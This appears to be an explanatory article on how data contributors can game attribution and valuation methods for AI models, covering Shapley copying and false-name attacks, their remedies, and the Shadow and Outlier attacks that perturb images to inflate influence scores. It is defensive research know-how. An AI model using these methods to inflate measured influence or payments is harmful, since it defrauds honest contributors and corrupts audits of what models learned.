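# How Data Contributors Behave Strategically When Their Influence on AI Models Can Be Measured

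## How a contributor's influence on a model is measured

AI models learn from material that people made, such as web pages, books, songs, photographs, medical records and ratings of a chatbot's answers. People made some of this material for pay, but most of it for other reasons. A data contributor is anyone whose material a model learns from or looks up, including people who don't know it does. Data attribution means estimating how much particular training data caused a model's behavior or one of its outputs. Data valuation turns these estimates into a score of the data's worth, usually to pay contributors or to choose among their data.

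Researchers in both fields have mostly treated the data as fixed and tried to measure its effect accurately. Once money or visibility depends on the measurement, contributors have a reason to manipulate the score itself, which may be easier than supplying better data. The ways they can manipulate it depend on how it is calculated.

### Training and retrieval

A contributor can affect a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. A page in the training set affects those weights, but its effect is mixed with the effects of all the other training text. Deleting the page later does not change a model that has already trained on it. In retrieval, the chatbot fetches web pages while it answers and writes its reply with their text available.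 This does not change the weights, and a page removed from the web soon stops affecting answers.

OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect pages for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, to collect them for search results. A site owner can allow either one and block the other.

"Attribution" means different things for retrieval and for training. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call attribution corroborative when it identifies a source that supports a statement, as the links under a chatbot's answer do, and contributive when it identifies the training data that led the model to produce the statement. A chatbot may cite a page that was not in its training data, and a training text may strongly influence an answer even if it never mentions the answer's subject. Contributors on the retrieval route mostly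 watch whether chatbots cite or repeat them, much as they once watched their search ranking. The mathematical methods of attribution apply to the training route.

### Leave-one-out and Data Shapley

To value data, we first need to measure how well the model performs, using a utility function, V. For any set S of contributors, V(S) is the score of a model trained only on their data, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) gives the example of a small neural network trained on the medical histories of 1,000 patients to predict heart disease. The utility is the network's accuracy on other patients, and the problem is how much of that accuracy to credit to each of the 1,000.

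Contributor i's marginal gain, V(S with i) − V(S), is the increase in utility V when their data is added to the data of a group S of other contributors. The simplest valuation, the leave-one-out value, uses only the gain from adding i to the group of all other contributors. To calculate it, we remove i's data from the full data set, retrain the model, and measure how much utility falls. The weakness of this method is that if two hospitals hold the same records, both get a value of zero, because removing either one leaves utility unchanged, even if the model would perform far worse without both.

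Data Shapley avoids this by averaging. The idea comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who asked how partners should divide what they earn together. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, credit each with the gain at the moment of joining, and average over every possible order. For n contributors the value of contributor i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S. The formula thus averages the gains within each group size and then across sizes.

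In an example with two contributors, A and B, a model scores 0 with no data, 6 with only A's data, 2 with only B's data, and 10 with both.

| | A's gain | B's gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joins first, then B | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B joins first, then A | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Shapley value (average) | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out value | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Data sets A and B are worth 2 more together than the sum of their separate values. Data Shapley splits this surplus between them, while leave-one-out credits the full surplus to each. A buyer with 10 to distribute would therefore owe 12 under leave-one-out.

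Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by three conditions that a fair valuation should meet. Data that never changes the score gets a value of zero. Two contributors who add the same amount to every group get equal values. If the score is a sum of several scores, a contributor's value is the sum of its values under each of them. Only a formula of this form meets all three conditions, and the factor 1/n makes the values sum to the whole gain. The formula belongs to a family called semivalues, which weight the marginal gains in different ways. The Banzhaf value, another semivalue, weights every group of other contributors equally.

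A contributor's value can be negative. When Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 British health centers by how much their patients' data helped to predict colon cancer, Nottingham scored well below zero. They suspected that this was because its patients were unusual. Age was the best predictor of the disease in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham, patients with and without the disease hardly differed in age. Ghorbani and Zou also stress that the value of data depends on the learning algorithm, the test and everyone else's data. A contributor's share can therefore fall when someone else contributes data.

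Calculating this value exactly takes too much computation when there are many contributors. Thirty contributors form more than a billion possible groups, and each group would need its own trained model. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the same value to share profits and offered faster approximations. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders in which to add the data, and stopped working through an order once more data barely changed the score. Both approaches still needed repeated training, which ruled out large models. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to compute the values while a single model trains, and the most efficient version adds almost no computation. The researchers could therefore apply the method to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training,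 in which a model learns from a huge body of mostly web text.

### Influence functions

The other main approach starts from a single output. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an old tool of statistics to estimate what would happen if a training example z counted for slightly more. Let L be the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. The influence of z on the loss at a test example t is

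I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) determines the direction in which training on z moves the model's weights, and ∇L(t) shows which weight changes affect the loss on the test example. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse corrects for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. If the result is negative, giving z more weight in training would lower the test loss, so z helps; if it is positive, z does harm. Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, so multiplying the influence by −1/n estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining.

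On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results Koh and Liang got when they actually removed examples and retrained. They also noticed that examples the model fits badly receive more influence, so outliers can dominate. A contributor who wants a high score could exploit this.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which language models do not do, and H is far too large to compute for them. Using approximations, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters (weights) in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that a text's influence falls to almost nothing when the order of its key phrases is reversed. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method did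 poorly on most of their tasks. They attributed this partly to the definition of influence itself, because a change in the weights does not necessarily produce a corresponding change in the model's behavior.

### Usefulness and influence

Data is useful if it improves the model, and influential if it changes the model's outputs, for better or worse. Data Shapley measures usefulness when its utility function is accuracy. Influence scores can measure either, depending on how examples are ranked. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) point out in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that ranking examples by the size of the score finds the most influential, while ranking by the signed score finds the most helpful or the most harmful. "Helpful" here means only that the example made a given output more likely, and that output may be false.

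If the only web page that lists a small museum's opening hours gets them wrong, a model that learned from it will repeat the error. The page has a lot of influence on that answer, but its usefulness is negative. The ten-thousandth page to mention that Paris is the capital of France has almost no influence or usefulness.

A contributor paid for usefulness has no reason to write the false page as long as the test set includes a question about the museum. That condition may not hold, because no test covers everything, and whoever picks the questions decides what counts as useful. A contributor paid for influence may earn a lot from the false page. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies roughly this kind of payment rule. For each of a set of test outputs, the developer pays a fixed sum to the owners of the k training examples with the highest attribution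 scores. Unusual examples tend to score high, so the rule favors them whether or not they improve the model.

The main reason to pay contributors for influence rather than usefulness is that usefulness often has no agreed measure. There is no accuracy score for a song, for example. A composer's complaint is also that the model used the work, whether or not the work improved the model, and influence is the natural thing to measure when the claim is about use. Propagandists and advertisers want influence for its own sake, even if nobody pays them for it.

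### What people use the scores for

In most of the literature, the purpose of measuring influence is to decide how to pay contributors. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) treats Shapley-based division of revenue as a field of its own. It also notes that anyone who has data can copy it at almost no cost, which makes a market for data awkward.

Developers also use scores to select training data. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second model to predict which of 2,000 candidate patients would have high scores, and added those patients to the training data first. Accuracy rose faster than when they added patients at random. The contributor's reward here is being included, which matters to people who want a model to repeat what they say.

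An audit traces a bad output back to the data behind it, and may lead to blame or deletion. Measuring influence can also help owners control how their data is used. OpenAI's crawler settings let a site owner refuse all training on their site, which doesn't require measuring influence. But an owner who wants to allow some outputs and forbid others, or to prove that a model relies on their work, needs to know where their data affects the model.

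### How reliable the scores are for language models

As of late 2026, attribution methods for language models find relevant data far more often than chance would, and recent fixes have improved them considerably. They are not yet reliable enough to determine how much a particular contributor should be paid.

Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody knows which documents a model actually learned a fact from. A model may have learned where Marie Curie was born from dozens of articles. In October, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by inventing facts. They took a finished 4-billion-parameter model and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on documents about made-up functions and made-up rules for sorting objects, so that only those documents could have supplied the answers. Then they had attribution methods rank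 the documents for each question and counted how many of the true sources ranked at the top.

TRAK, a gradient-based method, recovered about 90 percent of the sources for the made-up functions when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10 percent when it appeared in fifty. Over the same change, EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used, fell from 70 to 45 percent. When Yu and colleagues added decoys that were worded like the questions but were about something else, TRAK dropped almost to zero. BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s, did well throughout, though the invented names were unusually easy for it to match. The effect of repetition is a problem for contributors, because the gradient methods are less reliable at crediting any of them when more people have written down the same fact.

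Yu and colleagues traced the failure to averaging. The evidence for a fact sits in a few tokens (words or pieces of words), but a document's score averages over all its tokens. The standard loss weakens the signal further by multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. When the model has learned a fact with 99 percent confidence, only a hundredth of the signal remains. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The change of loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where deleting the documents TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent under the standard loss. However, the tests on invented facts used only one-token answers, and Yu and colleagues still advise caution in using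 document scores for credit or copyright.

Results from pretraining are weaker. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with and without the sentences that stated certain facts, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. Of the ten top-ranked sentences, at most 35 percent stated the connection between the two names in the fact in one text collection, and 26 percent in Wikipedia. Most of the rest mentioned only one of the names, such as Paris but not France. Error is only part of the explanation. Of the facts that its training text supported, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 right, and the model trained without the relevant sentences failed on only 261 of those. This suggests that much of a model's knowledge has no single source to credit. Sindlinger and colleagues still warn of unfair compensation.

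Different methods also give different results. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve of them on 35 fine-tuned models and found little agreement between families of methods; rankings based on gradients and those based on text similarity were practically uncorrelated. They observe that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Better approximations would not remove all of this disagreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a model simple enough for exact calculation and showed that removing an example and giving it more weight generally produce different rankings, so two auditors could both calculate correctly and pay different people.

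Influence is even harder to measure for free-form text, because a paragraph may combine facts, style and structure from many places. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) states that such text has no tractable ground truth. Resemblance between a document and the output is a poor substitute. The *DataDignity* (2026) benchmark tests whether methods can identify the document that supplied an answer among others that look similar. The best method ranked the right document in its top ten about 52 percent of the time.

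Developers can still use attribution if they follow up a score with an experiment. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper from November with no new experiments, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use attribution to suggest properties that make text worth learning from, then test those properties on new data. A high score for past influence isn't enough to show that similar text will help, since text that built an ability may add nothing once the model has it, and influential text may have taught the model a shortcut. Their main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues of toxic language in a small model. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10 percent, while a finer method that worked on tokens cut it by a factor of four to ten. Matlin and colleagues say their case fails if selection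 rules derived from attribution do not beat rules that take less compute to find, when both approaches use the same total compute.

They note that the scores of single documents do not add up to the effect of the group. A publisher with ten thousand pages therefore cannot work out its payment by adding up the scores of its pages. Similarly, the leave-one-out values of A and B added up to 12, although the data was worth 10.

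### What strategic contributors want

People who try to change their measured or actual influence have three main aims. Some want income, so they care about getting credit, whether or not they deserve it. Others want to persuade, such as a company that hopes chatbots will recommend its product or a government that hopes they will repeat its account of a war. These contributors care about their actual effect and may prefer that no one trace it to them, so they benefit when a method misses their influence. Others want to control which models or answers may draw on their work, and may withhold it to get better terms. A newspaper might have all three aims.

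Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that attribution research rarely considers participants who manipulate their scores. Even an inaccurate method can be manipulated if its errors follow a pattern. In the Wikipedia test by Sindlinger and colleagues, about a fifth of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a city and a date, apparently because the scoring formula gives a name more weight when little else surrounds it. A contributor who knew this and was paid according to the ranking would have an incentive to write fragments.

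## Copying and splitting data under Data Shapley payments

Contributors can manipulate Data Shapley even when a market calculates every value exactly, because the formula divides a model's utility among the accounts that submitted data, and contributors decide how many accounts to open and what to put in each. In a replication attack, a contributor submits copies or near-copies of the same data. In a false-name attack, or Sybil attack, one contributor poses as several. An attacker can combine the two by spreading copies over several accounts. These attacks don't improve the model, and they take less skill than perturbing data to raise its score. Researchers know about them from proofs and simulations rather than from working markets.

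### Copies

In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) designed a market in which sellers supply data for forecasts. In their main example, a logistics company wants to predict demand, and retail stores sell records of their foot traffic. The company states how much it would pay for a given gain in accuracy. The market trains a model on the stores' data, charges the company for the improvement and divides the revenue among the stores. The company cannot resell the data because it receives only the forecasts, but the stores can copy their own data for free.

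Suppose there are only two stores, A and B, and their data is identical. Data Shapley pays each of them 1/2 of the revenue. If A submits a second copy under another name, the market pays 1/3 to each of the three apparent sellers. A then collects 2/3 and B collects 1/3, even though the forecast is no better.

If n sellers have identical data and one of them submits k versions of it, counting the original, Data Shapley splits the revenue equally among n + k − 1 accounts, so the copier collects k/(n + k − 1) of it. With one honest competitor, the copier earns 3/4 of the revenue by submitting three versions and 9/10 by submitting nine. Each additional copy increases the copier's share, but by less than the one before.

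Leave-one-out would remove this incentive, but only by paying both stores nothing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore kept the Shapley value and added a penalty for similarity. A seller m receives

ψ(m) = φ(m) × exp(−λ Σ similarity(m, j))

where φ(m) is the seller's Shapley value, the sum runs over all other sellers j, and similarity is 1 for identical data. The number λ sets how harsh the penalty is. Each extra copy increases the number of versions that earn money, but it also makes every version more similar to the rest of the market. At λ = ln 2, one more copy halves the pay for each version. Going from one version to two then brings no gain, and any further copy brings a loss.

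With λ = 1, each of the two identical stores receives 1/(2e) of the revenue, or about 18 percent. If A adds a copy, its total drops to 2/(3e²), about 9 percent, so A has no financial reason to do it. However, even when neither store cheats, the penalty leaves them with only 37 percent of the revenue between them. The penalty applies to any resemblance, including that between two honest shops on the same street. Agarwal and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it encourages sellers to bring data that others lack.

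Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, object to the unpaid revenue and point out that the penalty does not stop a spiteful seller. In the example, A loses half of its income by copying its data, but B loses three quarters of its own. A company that competes with B elsewhere might accept that loss to hurt B.

Falconer and colleagues propose a different remedy for markets in which each seller supplies a column of data for a regression. To calculate a Shapley value, the market must simulate what the model would predict if some columns were missing. The usual method fills in the missing columns with values that are likely given the remaining columns. They trace the incentive to copy to this step. Using causal inference, they instead calculate what would happen if someone intervened to set the remaining columns, and they prove that the resulting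 payments resist copying. They tested the design on wind power forecasts. Not every model and utility function allows this calculation, so the design is not a general solution.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that a market with anonymous sellers cannot both pay out all of its revenue and resist copying if it pays equally for identical data. Suppose three accounts submit the same data. If they belong to three different sellers, each should get 1/3 of the revenue. If two belong to one seller, that seller should get no more than 1/2, the share for submitting the data once. The market receives the same submissions in both cases, so it must make the same payments, which give the seller with two accounts 2/3.

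### Why Banzhaf and leave-one-out resist copying

In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) worked out which semivalues, a family that includes Shapley and Banzhaf, make copying profitable. They assumed diminishing returns, meaning that data adds less to a large group of contributors than to a smaller group within it. They also assumed that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the same data.

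When the same data appears several times in Shapley's random joining order, only the first copy to arrive earns anything. The more copies there are, the earlier the first one tends to arrive, and under diminishing returns an earlier arrival earns more. In an example by Han and colleagues, a contributor's data adds 3 when it comes before the data of both other contributors, 2 on average when it comes between them, and 1 when it comes after both. The three cases are equally likely, so the Shapley value is 2. If the contributor adds one extra copy, the chances that the earlier of the two arrives in these positions become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the contributor's total rises to 7/3. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches 3, the value of the data on its own.

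The Banzhaf value weights every subset of the other contributors equally, which is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide whether each one is present. If a contributor submits the same data twice, each copy earns something only when the other is absent. This happens half the time, so the two copies together earn what the original would have earned alone. Three copies each earn a quarter of that amount, for a total of 3/4, and the total falls towards zero as more copies are added. Under leave-one-out, a single copy is enough to reduce the original's value to zero, because it makes the original redundant.

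Han and colleagues checked these results by training models on a forest-cover data set and two image collections. Under Shapley, the copier's share of total pay rose with each copy. The Banzhaf value resisted copying, as did their "Robust Shapley" value, which puts less weight on small groups. Leave-one-out values fluctuated with the randomness of training because each one depends on a single comparison. They also considered a copier who adds noise to avoid detection. If each noisy copy adds at most ε to the value of a group that already contains another version, k noisy copies earn at most (k + 1)ε more than exact copies would.

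The table shows the two identical stores' shares of the revenue under each of the four rules, before and after A submits one copy. The similarity penalty uses λ = 1.

| Payment rule | A's total | B's pay | Unpaid revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0 → 0 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.05 | 0.63 → 0.86 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0 → 0.25 |
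| Leave-one-out | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Banzhaf looks best for discouraging A, but it does little to protect B, who loses half of their pay while A loses nothing. It also discourages A only if the market leaves some revenue unpaid. If the market scales the Banzhaf values up to pay out all the revenue, the three identical accounts get 1/3 each, and A again gets 2/3.

A payment rule that gives people no reason to copy their own data may still let them profit from copying someone else's. In the example with gains of 3, 2 and 1, a newcomer with no data who copies the contributor's takes half of the contributor's Banzhaf value, leaving the contributor with 1 instead of 2. Under leave-one-out, the newcomer earns nothing, but the copying reduces the contributor's pay to zero.

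### Splitting data that works together

Diminishing returns do not always hold, because some data is worth little until it is combined with other data. Suppose a translation model is useless unless it has a set of English sentences, a set of French sentences and a table that matches them. A owns both sets of sentences and B owns the table. If A uses one account, A and B are equally necessary, and Data Shapley pays each of them 1/2 of the total payment. If A puts the English and French sentences in separate accounts, the three accounts are equally necessary and receive 1/3 each, so A collects 2/3.

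*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses this game. A has copied nothing and the data on offer is the same as before, but A gains because of how Shapley assigns credit for data that is only useful together. The account that arrives last completes the set and gets all the credit, and A holds two of the three accounts, so it is last two thirds of the time.

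In the general version, n contributors are all necessary, so each starts with 1/n. One of them splits into k accounts and collects k/(n + k − 1). Dividing the new pay by the old gives

gain = nk / (n + k − 1)

which is more than 1 whenever n and k are at least 2. With eight contributors, splitting into three accounts multiplies pay by 2.4. In a very large market the gain approaches k, so three accounts earn almost three times as much as one. This is also the gain from copying when all sellers have identical data. In both games every account has the same claim as every other, so the Shapley value amounts to equal pay per account.

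Burnat and Davidson use the game with A and B to prove that exact Shapley fairness is incompatible with full resistance to false names. Exact Shapley fairness means that every account receives its Shapley value in the game among the submitted accounts. Full resistance to false names means that no contributor can ever earn more by replacing one account with several. Any payment rule that meets the fairness requirement must pay A 1/2 when A uses one account. When A uses two, the rule must pay 1/3 to each of A's two accounts and B's one, so A gets 2/3. Splitting therefore raises A's pay, which full resistance to false names rules out.

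This proof needs only one example, so it doesn't show that splitting usually pays. A better way of calculating Shapley values won't solve the problem, since the payments in the example are already exact. Burnat and Davidson conclude that fairness between accounts is the wrong goal when contributors can create accounts at will.

The Banzhaf value also resists splitting better than the Shapley value does. Splitting data between two accounts never changes its total Banzhaf value, and in the game above, splitting it among three reduces the total by a quarter. But scaling the payments up to the full revenue makes splitting profitable again, just as it did for copying.

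### Paying clusters of similar data

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to calculate values for clusters of matching data instead of accounts. It has four steps.

1. The market compares the submitted data and links any items that seem to be the same. It can use file fingerprints, similarity scores, watermarks, timestamps or licence records. Everything connected by a chain of links forms one cluster.
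2. It replaces each cluster with a representative, for example by keeping one copy of each duplicate. Without this step, ten copies of an example could still affect training ten times over.
3. It trains models on different combinations of these representatives and calculates the Shapley value of each cluster. Banzhaf or another semivalue would also work.
4. It divides each cluster's value among the accounts whose data is in it.

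This removes all gain from false names if two conditions hold. The attack must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and the division within a cluster must give a contributor the same total however many accounts they use. In practice both will hold only roughly. Burnat and Davidson show that the gain is then at most the value of the attacker's data that ended up in new clusters, plus any change in the value of the existing clusters, plus an allowance for estimation error.

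The simulated market had eight providers, each holding 60 artificial examples for a simple classifier, and one provider cheated. The table shows the cheater's total pay divided by what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs. A value of 1 means that cheating made no difference to its pay.

| Attack | Shapley per account | Clusters by similarity | Clusters by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
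| Exact duplicates across accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-duplicates across accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Clean three-way split | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Clustering by similarity turned a 74 percent profit from duplicates into a small loss. It didn't reduce the gain from a clean split, in which the provider divided its 60 examples among three accounts without repeating any, because the accounts had no matching examples to link them. Records that trace each copy to its original source left the same gain of 1.61, because different examples have different sources even when one person owns them all. Only clustering by true ownership removed the gain, and ownership was known because the simulation had created the providers.

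The formula predicts a gain of 2.4 for eight providers and three accounts, well above the 1.60 in the table. Splitting paid less in the simulation than in the translation example because no provider in the simulation was indispensable. But in one larger run with eight providers of 100 news articles each, a clean three-way split multiplied pay by 3.96, more than the formula predicts. A single run is weak evidence for the exact figure, though it suggests that the smaller tests may understate the problem.

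### Choosing the similarity threshold

The market has to set a threshold for how similar two items must be before it links them. Burnat and Davidson used cosine similarity, which compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent two items and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Altered copies go undetected if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, the market merges the data of honest contributors who have similar material.

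The thresholds that made copying unprofitable varied by type of data. For photographs, near-duplicates became unprofitable at a threshold of 0.90 and stayed so above it. For news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 the copier's gain jumped to 1.78 because the altered copies were no longer similar enough for the market to link them. For film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 worked, but at 0.50 and 0.95 the copier earned about twice the honest amount.

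Very loose thresholds fail partly because of chaining. If A's data resembles B's, and B's resembles C's, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C have little in common. Burnat and Davidson could predict the workable range for film reviews from how similar the reviews were to each other and to slightly altered versions of themselves, which is useful to a market that wants to set its threshold in advance. But the upper end of the range depends on how much the attacker changes the copies. The near-duplicates in these tests were originals with a fixed amount of random noise added, whereas a real copier could keep rewriting a text until its similarity to the original fell just below the threshold.

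Merging honest contributors blurs their individual pay and can make false names more profitable than they would be with no defense. In another simulation, Burnat and Davidson started from the correct clusters and added errors at random. When the market failed to link 40 percent of the matching data, the gain from near-duplicates rose only to 1.13. When it wrongly linked data from different providers at the same rate, the gain reached 2.46, compared with 1.71 under ordinary Shapley payments.

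The cause was the rule that divided a cluster's value equally among its accounts. Suppose the market wrongly merges an attacker with one honest contributor. The attacker gets half of the cluster's value with one account and three quarters with three. Within a falsely merged cluster, the attacker can therefore earn more by opening more accounts, which clustering was meant to prevent.

Dividing by the number of distinct items from each account works better. With a 20 percent rate of wrong links, it lowered the gain from near-duplicates from 1.80 to 1.38 and the gain from clean splits from 1.82 to 0.84, making clean splits unprofitable. Burnat and Davidson recommend this method as the default. An honest contributor whose account is wrongly merged with another still has a grievance, because their pay now depends on the value of somebody else's data.

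### Shell companies and payment per item

Splitting data without copying it can also raise a contributor's total payment when data has diminishing returns. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this the shell-company attack, after firms that divide their business among subsidiaries. They study markets that treat each company's whole data set as one player, which is the natural way to pay publishers or record labels.

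Suppose that A and B each have two equally useful examples, and that a model scores 8 with one example, 12 with two, 14 with three and 15 with all four. Their contributions are equal, so each has a Shapley value of 7.5. If A now puts its two examples in separate accounts, B's two examples add 12 when B joins first, 6 when B joins second and 3 when B joins last. B's Shapley value falls to the average of these, 7, and the total for A's two accounts rises to 8. B can restore the even division only by splitting its examples too.

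Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises expected pay whenever the learning curve satisfies

U(s+3) − 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) − U(s) > 0

where U(s) is the expected score with s examples from the same source. Roughly, this means that each further example adds less than the last, and that this decline itself slows down. The gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the example have this pattern, and so do many real learning curves. Splitting is therefore profitable under ordinary conditions as well as in specially constructed games.

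They tested the attack by fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion on the logos of four brands, with 30 images per brand, and using group Shapley values to divide royalties for generated logos. When they split Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10 for each brand, both brands' total shares rose substantially, though the images were the same. For pictures generated from a request for a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite then received larger shares than Vodafone.

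The remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each item and pay a group the sum of its items' values. In the case with four equally useful examples, each is worth 15/4, so A gets 7.5 however many accounts it uses. Lee and colleagues call this the Faithful Group Shapley Value and prove that it is the only rule that satisfies adapted versions of the usual Shapley conditions and makes a group's pay independent of how everyone else's data is grouped. Under this rule, the royalty shares in the logo test stayed stable after the split.

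This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the rule does not preserve Shapley fairness between accounts. In the translation example, if the English and French sentences count as one item each, A gets 2/3 from the start and gains nothing by opening a second account. A could still gain by persuading the market to count one file as two items. Lee and colleagues assume that the items are fixed, but this is rarely true for text. A book might count as one item, thirty chapters or several thousand paragraphs.

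The method also needs many more calculations than valuing whole groups. Lee and colleagues found a shortcut in which the number of calculations grows only slightly faster than the number of items. If values of the same accuracy are estimated separately and added up, it grows roughly with the square of the number of items. But even with the shortcut, each step requires the utility of a model trained on a different selection of data.

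Paying per item does not stop copying, because each copy counts as another item. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a flat payment per example gave a clean split no advantage but multiplied a duplicator's pay by 1.77. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before calculating the values, and describe a general defense against both attacks as an open problem. Burnat and Davidson propose using clusters to deal with copies and payment per item to deal with splits, but have not tested the combination.

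### What identity checks add

A similarity check can show that two data sets match, but not whether they belong to the same person. Suppose two accounts submit the same temperature readings. They may belong to one person who wants to be paid twice, or to two people who took the readings independently. Burnat and Davidson prove that a market without further evidence must either let the copier profit or underpay the independent contributors. A better similarity measure would not help, because the data is equally similar in both cases, but knowing who owns the accounts would distinguish them.

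A market can also use ownership records to find clean splits, in which the accounts share nothing except an owner. If it pays each owner for all of their accounts together, it doesn't need to detect the split from the data or decide what counts as one item. If it merges honest contributors by mistake, it can at least divide the cluster's value without rewarding anyone for extra accounts.

To get this information, a market could verify identities before paying, as banks do, or link accounts by their behavior and licence records. Burnat and Davidson cite the computer scientist John Douceur's 2002 argument that an open system cannot prevent people from creating multiple identities unless it has a trusted authority or makes each identity costly. Domain names are the closest equivalent to accounts on the open web, and link farms have long exploited their low price.

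The check also has to establish who controls an account, which is harder than confirming that a real person or company opened it. A person who submits data through three relatives would pass an ordinary identity check three times, and so would a firm that submits data through three registered subsidiaries.

Verifying a seller's identity also doesn't establish authorship. A verified seller can upload someone else's photographs under their own name, and the ownership record will show one account with one owner. A similarity check could match the photographs to the photographer's files, but the market would still need evidence of who had them first.

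## Altering data to raise its measured influence

Someone who uses one account and owns their data can still raise its measured influence by editing it before submitting it. Identity checks and ownership records, which help against people who get paid twice for the same data, don't help here. The edits can be too small for a person to notice and need not make the data more useful. In experiments on small models, such edits multiplied a contributor's pay several times.

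### Paying for the most influential examples

Wang and colleagues studied a developer that retrains its model regularly and collects new data each time, as the makers of recommender systems do. It pays by the top-k rule, under which only the k most influential training examples for each test example earn money. It pays nothing for the rest, because small scores are the least reliable. A contributor's share of the money is

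share = (top-k places that the contributor's data fills) / (k × number of test examples)

With k = 100 and 1,000 test images, there are 100,000 places to fill. A contributor whose images fill 980 of them receives 0.98 percent of the money.

In most of the image tests, the developer first trained a model on 10,000 images from honest contributors. It then trained a second model on those images plus 900 more from honest contributors and 100 from the attacker. The attacker could make only small changes to real images, and could not see the other contributors' data, the test set, the model's weights or the scores. But the two models shared most of their training data, so whatever the attacker learned about the first was still roughly true of the second.

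### The Shadow Attack

In the Shadow Attack, the attacker practices on imitations of the developer's model. The attacker must know how the developer trains the model and have other data of the same kind as the developer's. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker trains 50 "shadow" models, each on a different random sample of this other data plus the images they plan to submit.
2. They score their images on the shadow models. For this they use one of the cheapest attribution methods, which multiplies the gradients of the training and test examples and ignores the Hessian.
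3. They change the pixels slightly in whatever direction raises the average score, and repeat this ten times.
4. They submit the altered images with the original labels.

The attacker aims for a higher average score because the payment changes only when an image enters or leaves a top 100. A tiny change to one pixel usually has no effect on the payment, so the attacker can't use it to tell which small changes help. In these tests, the attack still produced gains even though the developer used more advanced attribution methods than the attacker had practiced with. It also worked when the shadow models were smaller than the real one.

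### The Outlier Attack

The Outlier Attack requires less knowledge, because the attacker only needs to query the current model and see its confidence score for each answer. Starting from a picture of a handwritten 7, they might change one pixel at a time and keep each change that lowers the model's score for 7. They then submit the altered picture, still labeled 7. A person would see an ordinary digit, but the picture is an outlier compared with the rest of the training data.

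Labeling a 7 as a 1 would also create an outlier, but the wrong label would probably harm the model and receive a negative score, and the developer could spot it more easily.

The table shows the attacker's pay as a percentage of what the unaltered data would have earned, so 200 percent means double.

| Training data | Model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
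| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Logistic regression | Influence functions | 456% | 644% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional network | TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| Handwritten digits (a smaller set) | Small neural network | Data Shapley | 286% | 195% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | TRAK | 217% | 185% |
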